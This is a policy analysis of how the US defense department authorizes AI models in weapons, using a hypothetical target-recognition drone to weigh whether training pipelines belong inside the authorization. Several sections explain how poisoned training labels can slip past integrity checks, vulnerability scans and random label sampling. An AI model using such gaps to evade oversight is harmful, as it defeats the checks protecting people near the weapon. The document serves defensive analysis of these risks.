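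System owners should review the information a system produces at least at every reauthorization and consider whether the system's security category is still right. The example drone might start by finding vehicles and later, with a new model, estimate which unit they belong to. Those estimates could be more sensitive than the original output, so the official could recategorize the drone.

### The case for the official approach

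The approach needs no new law or new kind of official, because it uses the existing rule for items below the system level and the existing assessors, authorization package and authorizing official. A separate authorization for models would require finding people able to judge them, when the department already has few authorizing officials available.

A model also acts only through its host, so it cannot open a network connection or release a weapon unless the surrounding software lets it. The official who authorizes the host is therefore in a good position to limit the damage from a bad model, for example by requiring that the drone only propose targets to an operator. If one official signed for the model and another for the aircraft, neither would necessarily see how the two work together.

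Speed is probably the argument that matters most to the department. If every version of the example drone's detector needed its own ATO, crews might fly for months with a model that misses a vehicle the enemy has just introduced. Slow replacement would also be a security problem, because a program would take longer to withdraw a model it found to be flawed.

Political pressure also favours speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, said the department now treats barriers in authorization and testing as "operational risks". According to War on the Rocks, the department's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release. In May 2026 the House Armed Services Committee's draft *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* included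 a framework for rapidly authorizing models on the department's shared AI platforms. It would also have the department set requirements for rapidly revalidating AI systems that influence the use of force.

However, the approach does not guarantee speed. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI product joined the department's list of tools for unclassified work only after months of security testing. Testing a whole service is a much bigger job than testing a replacement file for a drone, but the example suggests that most of the delay may come from testing, which a program would have to do whether or not the model needed its own ATO.

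Supporters can also answer the complaint that the approach ignores development. The department already requires authorization for training environments, and it writes in the guide that DoD organizations "must" hold their suppliers to the same security standards as the organization that uses the system. If everyone did this, the official authorizing the weapon would not need to extend the boundary, because another official would have assessed the training cluster and the supplier would have met an equivalent standard. This is the strongest argument for the approach, but it depends on programs following advice they can partly decline.

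### Much of the guide is optional

The guide is advisory, so programs decide which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible. But Instruction 8510.01 requires the host's ATO and the Assess Only step for a model. Programs have much more freedom over the AI-specific parts, such as how closely to examine training data.

The guide only partly exempts systems already in operation. Organizations should still use it when they update an existing AI system, where feasible, and during their annual review of controls. An older drone would thus come under the guide gradually, if its program office chose to follow it.

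In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defense policy law, Congress ordered a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026. The policy must address model tampering, supply chain attacks, and security throughout a system's life cycle. The law does not require a change to the authorization boundary, so the department could comply by turning the current guide into binding policy.

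Public evidence about practice is limited. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Daniel Corbin, a technical director in the Marine Corps office responsible for information, said at a February conference that his team was for now treating AI like traditional IT in security certification. Concerns persisted about data injection and about manipulation of models after deployment. Corbin said his worry was whether a new system would put the rest of the network at risk.

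Corbin's account fits the official approach, which applies existing procedures to an unfamiliar component. It also shows a likely weakness, because a team that mainly checks whether a system endangers the network may not check whether someone has already tampered with the system's model. Gaurang Dave, the chief technology officer of Marine Corps Systems Command, told the same audience that many AI products arrive as a "black box". Their remarks concern one service and do not describe a weapon, so they do not establish how programs treat target-recognition models.

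### Between the security assessor and the tester

The guide says that "Authorizing officials are not responsible for model performance", which could leave no one clearly responsible for a poisoned model. The department adds that performance figures should inform the official's risk decision. This division of labour is sensible for most purposes, since an expert in network security may not know how accurate a vehicle detector should be.

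Poisoning does not fit the division because it can be an attack whose only symptom is poor performance. Suppose someone bribed the labeller to mark the truck in the earlier example as a civilian vehicle. The cybersecurity team scans the drone's software for vulnerabilities listed in public databases and finds none, because a wrong label is not a software flaw. The team also runs an integrity check and confirms that the aircraft holds exactly the file the laboratory approved, but that file was already poisoned when the laboratory approved it.

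The test center then finds that the drone recognizes most vehicles 95 percent of the time but this truck only 70 percent of the time, and it reports the shortfall. The laboratory concludes that it needs more pictures of the truck and orders them from the same contractor. Everyone has done their assigned job, but nobody has asked whether someone caused the shortfall deliberately.

The department's definitions make this more likely. Instruction 8510.01 defines cybersecurity risk as the probability of exposure, loss of critical assets and sensitive information, or reputational harm from an attack or breach "within an organization's network". The bribery took place at a contractor, and it causes a drone to misjudge a truck. An official could stretch the definition to cover this, but only if the idea occurred to them. The instruction also leaves functionality testing to a separate policy, and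 the AI guide leaves performance expectations to the Responsible AI Toolkit.

The authorizing official should see the test results because they are supposed to be in the package. The instruction requires programs to submit cybersecurity test results to the official, and the assessor's report is supposed to include results from developmental and operational tests in general. Under the AI guide, the model's own test results should go in too. An official who saw results of 95 percent for most vehicles and 70 percent for one could withhold the ATO until someone explained the difference.

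The reply is probably right that the figures would reach the official, although the duty to submit results directly is explicit only for cybersecurity tests. But it doesn't settle who has to investigate. A weak score on one vehicle has many innocent explanations, such as too few pictures or a shape that resembles another truck, and an official who isn't responsible for performance has little reason to rule them out. Programs could narrow this gap without moving the boundary by requiring testers to refer any unexplained failure on a particular type of target to the cybersecurity team, which would then examine the labels. The reply also depends on tests revealing the poisoning, and whether they can is a separate question.

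Waivers could weaken the reply further. War on the Rocks describes a board, created under the January 2026 strategy, that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The AI guide and the detailed rules of Instruction 8510.01 are not statutes, though the instruction implements one. If the board waived a performance test for a drone, the package would have no result from that test.

*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the September 2026 instruction on software requires DoD organizations to verify that an AI capability's performance benchmarks are sufficient before they deploy it, and to keep monitoring them afterward. Organizations must also record, in the software's evidence package, the models, versions and significant data sets they use to generate or test the software. The recording requirement seems to apply to AI tools that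 help programmers, so it may not cover a vehicle detector's training images.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), Congress also created a team, led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer, to oversee the assessment of AI models across the department. The law calls for an assessment of major AI systems by 2028. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the team's assessment framework is to include performance standards. If those standards required an explanation for uneven results as well as a minimum score, someone would have to investigate why the example drone keeps missing one truck.

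## The view that training and data systems should come under the weapon's authorization

Under the official approach, the weapon's authorizing official first sees the vehicle detector as a finished file with some paperwork. Critics argue that this is too late, because anyone who wanted to corrupt the detector would already have done it on computers the official never examined. They propose bringing the training and data systems under the weapon's authorization in some form.

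### Training fixes the model's behaviour

Programmers write the instructions in ordinary flight software, and a reviewer can read them. A trained model recognizes a truck using numbers, called weights, that are set during training rather than written by a programmer. The training cluster runs the model on a labelled image, measures how far its answer is from the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for the whole collection of images, usually many times.

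In flight, the drone's computer supplies the camera image and calculates the model's output. The model's weights all come from the laboratory, and they depend on the images and labels processed on the cluster.

An attacker who wants the drone to overlook one type of truck can therefore either alter w on the aircraft's computer or change the labels before training. Altering w requires getting past the host system's protections, and an integrity check would probably catch the altered file. Changing the labels gets past that check, as in the case of the bribed labeller, and the program then copies the resulting weights to every aircraft. If changing the labels is at least as useful to an attacker as altering w, the system that produces the weights needs as much protection as the one that runs them.

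This argument is stronger for integrity than for confidentiality or availability. The drones can fly without the cluster, so its availability matters little to the weapon. Its need for confidentiality depends on how sensitive the images are. Officials rate the three separately under CNSSI 1253, so they could rate the cluster high for integrity and low for availability. The cluster would then be "as critical as the weapon" only for integrity, which matters for the cost discussed later.

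Defenders of the official approach can point out that the human operator is a safeguard against false targets, but the operator cannot review a truck that the drone never proposes as a target.

### Three ways to widen the authorization

Widening could mean one enlarged boundary, a separate ATO that the weapon's official must review, or a joint authorization.

The program office could enlarge the weapon's authorization boundary to include its development systems, so that one official signs one package. Because NIST's definition of the boundary excludes separately authorized systems, the laboratory would have to set aside part of its cluster and model store for the drone, and its own official would have to give up authority over that part.

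With a reviewed ATO, the weapon's authorization boundary does not change. The laboratory gets an ATO for its development environment, as policy already appears to require. The weapon's authorizing official may not sign until they have read the laboratory's authorization package and judged the remaining risk acceptable for a weapon. This review is the only new requirement, and the department's AI guide does not impose it.

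NIST allows several officials, from the same organization or different ones, to share responsibility for one system through a joint authorization. They plan the work together, write down their terms and accept the risk jointly. Carroll notes that a system that crosses the areas of several officials already needs either independent or joint authorizations from all of them. But under NIST's guidance, a joint authorization lasts only as long as the officials agree. If the laboratory's official withdrew in a dispute over a server room, the drone could lose its authorization while crews were flying it.

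For the example drone, the forms would cover the following.

| Element | One enlarged boundary | Reviewed ATO | Joint authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived sensor imagery | Only the copy that the laboratory takes for the drone | The agency's package, if the agency shares it | Only if the agency's official joins |
| Labelling service | Yes, if the contract lets assessors in | No, because it has no ATO to review | Yes, if the contract lets assessors in |
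| Pretrained public model | The laboratory's copy | The laboratory's copy | The laboratory's copy |
| Rented cloud training cluster | The laboratory's part | The laboratory's part | The laboratory's part |
| Stored model versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test environment | Yes, if the test center gives up its own ATO for the drone's part | Yes | Only if the test center's official joins |
| Ground station | Yes, as now | Yes, as now | Yes |
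| Computer on the aircraft | Yes, as now | Yes, as now | Yes |

No version of this view would bring the company that published the public model under the weapon's authorization, so the official would learn what the laboratory downloaded but nothing about how the company trained it. Every version also leaves the cloud provider's own data centers under the provisional authorization.

The reviewed ATO, which changes existing arrangements least, does not cover the labelling service, where the bribed employee in the earlier example worked. The other two forms cover it only if the contract includes a right of access. An official who adopted the reviewed ATO would need a separate check on the labels, such as having a government team relabel a random sample.

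### Controls that already reach the development side

Several controls in NIST's catalogue give an official grounds to ask about development without inventing a new rule.

SA-3(1), an addition to the control on development life cycles, requires an organization to protect its preproduction environments "commensurate with risk" throughout that life cycle. NIST counts development, test and integration environments as preproduction, which covers both the laboratory's cluster and the test center's. The protection required depends on whose risk counts. Modest protection of a research cluster may be enough if the risk is to the laboratory, but the cluster needs more if the risk is to people near a drone that misidentifies a truck. The control does not specify which risk applies, but it allows the weapon's authorizing official to insist on the second reading.

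CM-4(1) requires an organization to analyze changes in a separate test environment before it makes them in the operational one, looking for security effects that come from flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility or "intentional malice". Under this control, the drone's crews could not load a new detector straight from the laboratory. Because the analysis covers malice, the people analyzing the new version would also have to consider whether someone caused the drone to recognize the truck only 70 percent of the time. An official who relies on the test center's findings also has a reason to care who can log in there.

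SA-10 and SA-15 are the two controls on developers that the AI guide's lists omit. SA-10 requires the developer to control changes, record the possible security effects of each approved change, and track and report security flaws. SA-15 requires the buyer to review the developer's process and tools at set intervals. For the example drone, SA-10 would cover a switch to a new batch of labels, and SA-15 would cover the training scripts and their settings.

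NIST's standard baselines include SA-10 and SA-15 for moderate- and high-impact systems, CM-4(1) only for high-impact systems, and SA-3(1) for none. CNSSI 1253 sets its own baselines for national security systems and can include more controls, but an official who wanted SA-3(1) might have to add it separately.

The controls that support this view also provide an argument against it, because if the weapon's security plan can already require evidence about the laboratory, the boundary may not need to move. Moving it would change who does the checking. Under SA-10 alone, the developer keeps the records and the assessor reads whatever the developer supplies. With the cluster inside the boundary, the weapon's assessor can log in, compare the records with the machine, and interview the engineers. The reviewed ATO falls between the two, since an assessor tests the cluster but is chosen by the laboratory's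 official.

### SolarWinds and the build servers outside everyone's boundary

The best-known attack on a development environment involved ordinary software. In 2019, attackers entered the network of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion product organizations use to monitor their networks. The US government later identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The attackers put a small program on SolarWinds' build servers, which turn source code into a finished product, and left the engineers' stored source code untouched. When the servers began to build Orion, the program swapped one source file for an altered copy, and it put the original back when the build ended. SolarWinds signed the result with its genuine certificate and, from March 2020, sent it out as a routine update. Nearly 18,000 customers received it. The attackers went on to exploit a much smaller group,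 which the White House put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security firm FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own network.

Federal agencies ran Orion inside systems that their own officials had authorized, but SolarWinds's build servers lay outside those systems' authorization boundaries. The update had a valid signature, and a poisoned detector would pass the drone's integrity check in the same way.

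It is much less clear that a wider boundary would have stopped the attack. SolarWinds' own staff missed it for over a year, on servers they ran every day. An outside assessor visiting for a week or two would probably have missed it too, since the attackers' program acted only during builds. Thousands of customers also could not each have inspected the company. Inspection would be more practical for the example drone, because the laboratory makes the detector for one weapon and one official could reasonably visit.

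After the attack, SolarWinds began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results, so that tampering in one would show up as a difference. This check would be harder for the laboratory. Two training runs on the same images often produce different weights even when nobody has interfered, so the laboratory could not simply compare the weights of two detectors.

The federal government's main response, a May 2021 executive order, directed NIST to write guidance on secure development and agencies to ask suppliers to attest that they followed it. The order did not put suppliers' build servers inside agencies' authorization boundaries. SolarWinds is therefore convincing evidence that a build environment can be the weakest point of a well-guarded system, but only weak evidence that authorization is the right way to guard it.

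### What auditors found at six AI projects

The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), its internal watchdog, has looked directly at the places where the department develops AI. For DoD OIG's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020), report DODIG-2020-098, auditors visited six projects between April 2019 and March 2020. Four belonged to the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force, and two to contractors. They found security weaknesses at all six:

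- Three sites did not consistently require strong passwords or a second proof of identity.
- Three did not properly monitor what users did on the system.
- Three did not lock idle sessions soon enough.
- Five had gaps in physical security.
- One contractor did not scan its network for vulnerabilities, and the other's virus scans skipped subfolders.

At the Marine Corps site, a card reader controlled the door to the server room, but the auditors found the master key unattended on a desk. The chief analyst there said the network faced no threats because it had no internet connection and he trusted the people working on the project, but a bribed insider could have taken advantage of these conditions.

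The Air Force project ran on a network outside the Defense Department. Its administrator said that the data were open-source and did not need protection, and that the laboratory would move the project to a department network if the data became sensitive. The general in charge of the Army site likewise said that many of the safeguards were not required until the site handled classified data.

Both answers make sense if the danger is theft, the auditors' main worry, but they do little against poisoning, because an attacker can alter a public image as easily as a secret one and the model learns from it either way. This is the audit's best support for the wider view, because a laboratory tends to protect data according to how secret they are, while the official authorizing a weapon would have to consider what the model will eventually do.

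The audit has limits as evidence. DoD OIG chose six of 446 projects without statistical sampling, so nobody can infer how common the weaknesses were. The published version redacts the projects' names, and readers cannot tell whether any of the models went into a weapon. Some sites fixed problems during the audit. The Navy rejected the finding about its site, arguing that the baseline for a system it had rated moderate for integrity did not include the extra physical safeguard the auditors wanted.

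The auditors also did not recommend a wider boundary. They held the sites to requirements that already applied, and blamed military organizations that did not keep checking their controls and contracting offices that did not verify contractors' compliance. A defender of the official approach could conclude that the department should enforce its existing rules. Supporters of a wider boundary can reply that the people responsible for enforcing those rules had little stake in the result, and that the official who must authorize a drone would have more.

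Follow-up has been slow. An undated DoD OIG entry on a shared website for federal inspectors general still lists three recommendations to the services as open, covering passwords, monitoring for unusual activity, and securing server rooms and their keys. DoD OIG's November 2024 *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* found that the office was late with the department's AI policy and with a plan for carrying out its AI strategy. That evaluation concerned governance, so the 2020 audit remains the main public review of controls on the development side.

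### The cost in time and people

The obvious objection to widening the boundary is that it would add work to an authorization process that is already overloaded. Carroll writes that an authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. One program run through the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, faced a backlog of more than a year.

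Carroll also reports a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which authorization took up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to the officials' websites. The reasons given for projects lasting over a year included unclear or inaccessible expectations.

The RMF can also burden smaller projects. *Recommendations for Improving Agility in Risk Management* (Odell, DePuy and colleagues, 2017), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes an urgent project that took 72 days to buy, develop and test, and then more than 210 days to get through the RMF. The team wrote a 600-page package, which reviewers sent back three times, once over a change in formatting. The process cost an estimated six times as much as the equipment, and the resulting ATO covered a single installation.

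None of this evidence measures what a wider scope would add. The 36 months is the longest case in the survey, not the average. The firm is unnamed, its clients are not a random sample, and Carroll found no baseline data for comparison. The 210 days comes from a single project from 2017. The evidence does suggest that much of the time goes on finding the right official, getting into websites and learning what each office wants.

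If that is right, the number of organizations involved matters more than the number of computers. The reviewed ATO and the joint authorization would be slower than they look, because each adds officials with their own templates and habits. Carroll describes authorization packages so tightly restricted that other officials sometimes do not know they exist. With one enlarged boundary, the program would not need a second official, but the first would have to understand flight controls, cloud accounts and image labelling.

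Expertise may be the more serious shortage. In Carroll's invented story of a drone swarm, the assessor has one to two weeks for the visit and has never worked with AI. The engineers spend weeks translating their work into compliance language, and some of the documents the assessor expects cannot exist for a trained model. Carroll also argues that judging a model's training data takes very different skills from completing an RMF package, and that assessors already ask for paperwork about physical hardware when they assess cloud systems. Sending such an assessor to the laboratory's cluster might lengthen the package without making the assessor any more likely to notice the mislabelled trucks.

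The same story also weakens the cost objection. The swarm's program needs a separate environment where the contractor can develop and test updates, and that environment requires its own ATO. Guidance doesn't make clear whether the environment counts as a national security system, so the program secures it to the stricter standard as a precaution. If programs already pay for this, reviewing the ATO adds only the cost of reading a package that already exists. Carroll's environment is for software updates, and a cluster for training models may be larger and change more often, but the same reasoning applies.

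The wider boundary would also have to apply across the department. Carroll describes "authorizing official shopping", in which programs look for an official who will take them on and, often, ask for less. If only a few officials insisted on reviewing the training cluster, programs in a hurry would learn to avoid them.

### New deadlines for officials

Congress has meanwhile told officials to decide faster. Section 1521 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) covers accountability in the ATO process. According to Carroll, it sets mandatory timelines, creates a way to escalate and appeal stalled cases, and requires written justification for delays and twice-yearly reports to Congress on decisions, denials and workforce qualifications.

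The length of the deadline is uncertain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’26 Defense Policy Bill Takes Aim at Speed*, a July 2025 version of the bill let the department's chief information officer set the deadline and let applicants appeal to a board after 180 days without a decision. Neither Carroll nor the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) gives a number of days for the enacted section.

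The Congressional Research Service describes the timelines as applying to "cloud-hosted platforms, services, and applications". The example drone is none of these, but the laboratory's rented cluster probably is. The deadlines could therefore apply to the laboratory's official but not the weapon's, which would add pressure to hurry the work that supporters of the wider view want examined more carefully. An enlarged boundary would make it even less clear how the timelines apply, since a single package would contain both a cloud service and an aircraft. AFCEA, a military communications association, reports that the act's expedited review covers hardware as well as software, so the drone might benefit from that provision.

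Deadlines do not necessarily make the wider view unworkable. An official who has to justify a delay in writing could cite the laboratory's failure to supply its package, and that requirement might lead the laboratory to supply it. But an official who is short of staff and facing a deadline is more likely to leave the cluster out.

### Wider scope without full depth

The best reply to the cost objection is that an official can decide what the authorization covers separately from how closely to examine it. The official can include the training cluster and examine only the things that could change the model's weights.

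Organizations are already expected to tailor their controls under the RMF. Odell and colleagues proposed doing this once for equipment in the field as a class, using an "overlay", a standard set of additions and deletions. The controls they suggested removing or changing included those for emergency lighting, visitor records and internet telephony. The department had planned such an overlay earlier but never finished it.

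An overlay for training environments would look quite different, although it too could omit emergency lighting. Odell and colleagues also listed audit record retention as a control that might not suit the field. On a training cluster, it may be among the most important controls, because the logs could be all that remains after the laboratory returns its rented machines.

For the example drone, a light version might ask the following of each element outside the present boundary:

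- Cluster and model store: full testing of who can log in, who can change files, and whether the logs survive.
- Labelling service: a government recheck of a random sample of labels.
- Imagery archive: a reading of the agency's existing assessment.
- Public model: a record of its source and exact version.
- Test environment: a check on who can alter the test images or the results.

Section 1534 of the same defense act could reduce the work this requires. It creates a task force to write standard requirements for AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments for experimenting with and training models. If laboratories trained weapon models in environments that met one standard, an official could learn to review one kind of authorization package.

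Deciding what to skip also takes expertise, which weakens the reply. Carroll notes that some officials want every control in place before they sign, while others accept a small critical set, so a light review could grow into a full one under a cautious official. It could also become a form that nobody reads, leaving an official formally responsible for a cluster they know nothing about.

Having the weapon's authorizing official review the laboratory's authorization to operate (ATO), along with a short list of integrity controls, holds up reasonably well against the cost objection. The laboratory should have the ATO anyway, and the official would learn things that the present package need not contain. Enlarging the weapon's boundary to include the training cluster makes sense mainly where the program office runs its own cluster. A joint authorization seems worth the trouble only for a few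 weapons whose laboratories work on little else. Under all three options, the official would be judging the cluster as it stood on one date, and a laboratory that retrains every month would soon change it.

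## The view that the development pipeline should be authorized and monitored continuously

An official could approve the laboratory's process for producing detectors instead of reviewing the cluster on a single date. If the process is sound and someone keeps monitoring it, crews could load each new version without waiting for another approval. People find this attractive mainly because of the months that programs now lose to authorization, which Carroll documented.

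The idea comes from ordinary software development, where programmers send new code into a pipeline, a chain of automated tools that builds, tests and delivers the program. The pipeline has checkpoints, called gates, that block any release that fails a check. Under a continuous authorization to operate (cATO), the authorizing official accepts the risk of the pipeline, the team that runs it and the system that receives its output. A release that passes every gate then goes out under the existing authorization.

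### From Kessel Run to the 2024 criteria

Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, made the idea well known in the department. It wrote planning tools for the centers that direct air operations, and its users wanted changes within days. In 2018 it obtained a continuous authorization, which let it release new versions without a separate approval for each.

In February 2022 the department's chief information security officer turned the practice into policy with a memorandum on cATO. An organization that wants a cATO has to show three competencies:

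- Continuous monitoring. Staff can see at any time whether the RMF controls inside the system's boundary are working.
- Active cyber defence. Staff can detect an attack and respond to it in real time.
- An approved DevSecOps reference design. DevSecOps is a way of working in which programmers, security staff and operators share tools and responsibility, and the department publishes model designs for it.

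The department added evaluation criteria and an implementation guide in 2024 so that programs would know what evidence to produce for each competency. A cATO still depends on the authorization boundary, because the monitoring covers only what is inside it. If the training cluster is outside the drone's boundary, a cATO for the drone alone would not cover the cluster. The pipeline therefore needs its own authorization or must be included in the weapon's.

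For ordinary code, the evidence at each gate looks roughly like this:

1. Before the build, a second programmer reviews the change, and the pipeline records who wrote it and who approved it.
2. During the build, the pipeline uses clean machines and lists every outside component that goes into the program.
3. During testing, tools scan for known vulnerabilities and check that the program still does its job.
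4. At release, the pipeline signs the finished file and stores the evidence with it.
5. After release, staff watch the running version and can restore the previous one.

Recent policy specifies some of these checks. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, the department's September 2026 software instruction requires a risk assessment of each third-party component, covering the trustworthiness of its source, its dependencies and possible foreign influence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety.

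The Army is also trying to automate the production of authorization evidence. MeriTalk's *Army's Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval* describes a pilot in which vendors connect to Army pipelines, scan their code with commercial AI models and generate material for an ATO package. Government officials still make the risk decision, so Gatekeeper speeds up the preparation of an ordinary authorization but offers less than a cATO.

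### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

The construct that the department announced in September 2025 would make continuous authorization the norm. *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, an official chart from the department's chief information officer (CIO), matches the construct's five phases to the RMF's seven steps. The last column applies the phases to the example drone.

| Phase | Main activity | RMF steps | The vehicle detector |
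|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose functional and security requirements | Prepare, Categorize, Select | The program office decides what the detector must recognize |
| Build | Put the secure design in place | Implement | The laboratory trains the first versions |
| Test | Validate and stress-test the system | Assess | The test center tries them on recorded flights |
| Onboard | Switch on automated monitoring | Authorize | The first drones enter service |
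| Operations | Watch dashboards and respond to alerts | Monitor | Crews load new versions |

The chart places initial operating capability, when the first units can use a system, in the Build phase, two phases before authorization. Instruction 8510.01 requires a valid authorization before a system operates, so the chart is probably imprecise rather than a rule change, but a program manager could misread it as one.

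The construct also has ten tenets: automation, critical controls, continuous monitoring and ATO, DevSecOps, cyber survivability, training, enterprise services and inheritance, operationalization, reciprocity, and cybersecurity assessments. The DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* describes each in about a sentence. Inheritance means sharing "security controls, policies, or risks" to reduce the compliance burden, and reciprocity means accepting other organizations' assessments. Both would encourage the drone's program office to rely on whatever the laboratory's official had already accepted, and neither definition includes checking whether that official had considered use in a weapon.

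The department designed much of this for networks. In the Operations phase, a watch officer at a cyber defence provider can disconnect a system that poses a high risk. Disconnecting a compromised ground station would protect the department's network, but disconnection would do nothing about a poisoned detector on a drone already in the air.

### What the department has issued by late 2026

The construct has not replaced the RMF. Its public documents are the announcement, the chart and the tenets. AFCEA's *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy* reported in late 2025 that a government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan. In the same article, Magdalena LoGrande, an engineer at the contractor Sigma Defense, wondered whether the construct was "just a cosmetic change", since the RMF had already been moving in the same direction and had mainly lacked enforcement and support from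 leaders.

Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate’s mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026) reports that the department had still not released its RMF update by February 2026, and that a Navy command was sending in suggestions for what its staff call "RMF Next". In July the DoW CIO's library listed the 2022 cATO memorandum and the 2024 criteria, but no instruction for the construct. Even the page of tenets includes a promise of training for "RMF practitioners".

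Congress also seems to expect the RMF to continue. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that a bill the committee approved in June would direct the department to standardize and modernize the RMF across the services.

The September software instruction is the newest binding rule on pipelines. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, it requires DoD organizations to treat their delivery pipelines as critical infrastructure and to authorize, monitor and protect them in proportion to the mission. This is the best support in current policy for authorizing the development side. If the laboratory's cluster counts as such a pipeline, its protection should reflect the drone's mission of finding targets, even if the images are public.

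Probably not everyone would count training a model as software development. The Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a guide for the department's software teams, explicitly excludes model training and fine-tuning. It covers AI tools that help write software, and it warns that many teams are still building the monitoring that a cATO requires. The U.S. Army (2024), however, counts weapons among the products of software development and includes the modification of open-source products in its definition. Fine-tuning a public model to recognize military vehicles looks a lot like such a modification.

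No published cATO criteria deal with AI systems; the 2024 criteria are for DevSecOps. The closest prospect is the assessment framework for AI models that Congress ordered in the 2026 defense act. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives its date as June 2027 and lists its subjects as performance, testing, security and ethical use. None of these requires the department to specify when an official may approve a training process instead of a model.

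### The rapid-deployment framework in Congress

Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create an Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework, intended to put AI systems on the department's platforms within 30 days of their public release. It calls for adversarial testing, supply chain risk assessments, reuse of earlier authorization documents, inherited controls and continuous monitoring. A registry would track each system's versions, performance and security status.

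The committee approved the bill, including the framework, by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The full House passed its version by 219 to 206 on 22 July. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. If this Congress ends without passing the bill, the next one will have to start again.

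Even if the bill became law, the framework would not apply to the example drone. The bill limits it to centrally managed platforms that serve several parts of the department, and excludes any platform for "a single program, system, or mission application". The framework covers chatbots and similar services that companies have already released. The laboratory might benefit indirectly if it took its starting model from such a platform, because someone would already have tested that model and recorded its version.

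Section 1513 of the bill is more relevant to weapons and has attracted less notice. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including criteria for fielding them quickly after material changes to "software, models, data, or operational context". Those criteria could specify which retrained detectors an official may approve without a new review and which need one. The bill does not require the department to examine how a new model was produced.

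### Gates for a detector

Nobody has published gates for training, so the following is a sketch of possible gates for the example drone. It assumes that the laboratory's official authorizes the pipeline and that the weapon's official agrees to accept the pipeline's releases on stated conditions.

The dataset gate would come first. The pipeline would compare each image with the copy in the intelligence agency's archive to detect any alterations made in transit. It would record which labeller marked each image and when. It would also compare the new batch with earlier ones. For example, if trucks of one type made up 4 percent of the last five batches and 1 percent of this one, the gate would hold the batch until someone explained the drop. A government team would relabel a sample, and a named person would then approve the dataset and lock its contents.

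For the training run, the gate would allow only an approved dataset, an approved copy of the public model, and training scripts that a second engineer had reviewed. The pipeline would record the settings, the machines and every account that accessed the job, and would send the logs somewhere the laboratory's engineers cannot edit them. An assessor could then review the run even after rented machines had gone back to the provider, to the extent that the logs captured what happened.

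A set of weights would need different checks. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when a computer opens the file, so the gate would reject those formats or scan them for such code. The test center would run the candidate on its recorded flights and report results for each vehicle type beside those of the version now in service. A fall from 95 to 70 percent on one type of truck would stop the release even if the average had risen. If the candidate passed, the pipeline would sign the file, and the ground station would reject anything without that signature.

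The authorized pipeline would include three of the drone's eight elements: the laboratory's part of the cluster, the model store and the test environment. The test center has its own ATO, so it would have to agree to the arrangement. The ground station and the aircraft's computer would stay under the weapon's ATO and receive the pipeline's output. The imagery archive, the labelling service and the public model would stay outside, and the pipeline would examine only what it receives from them.

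### Where training differs from building code

A programmer who reviews a change to ordinary code usually reads a few dozen altered lines and can ask what each one does. Someone who reviews a batch of labelled images can check that each label fits its picture, but cannot tell from any single label what the model will learn from the whole batch. Reading the trained model's weights does not help either, because even a small change in the data alters nearly all of them.

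Sampling the delivered data is a weak substitute for continuous monitoring because ordinary mistakes can hide sabotage. Suppose a labelling contractor delivers 300,000 images, and a bribed employee has marked 3,000 pictures of one military truck as civilian. A government team that relabels 300 images at random should find about three of the sabotaged ones. If honest labellers get 2 percent wrong, the team will also find about six ordinary mistakes. Nine errors would not look alarming, since honest work alone would produce at least that many about 15 percent of the time. An acceptance test that allowed any error rate under 5 percent would pass this batch.

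The team would learn more by asking what kind of errors it had found. Three errors that all misclassify the same truck as a civilian vehicle are much more suspicious than nine scattered ones. But someone has to anticipate sabotage and write that question into the gate.

The volume of material to review is also a problem. The department's guide on AI workflows warns that reviewers who cannot keep up with the output of AI tools provide "compliance theater, not assurance". Two government analysts who had to relabel thousands of images every month to keep the pipeline on schedule would have the same problem.

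Training is also harder to repeat exactly than a software build, so the laboratory could not simply copy SolarWinds' comparison of separate builds. Training starts from random choices, and processors that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Engineers can often force an exact repeat by fixing the random choices, the software and the type of machine, though this usually slows training. A laboratory that rents whatever machines are available may not be able to do this.

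Even an exact repeat of the training run would reveal only interference with the machines. If the labels are wrong, two runs without interference will produce the same bad detector.

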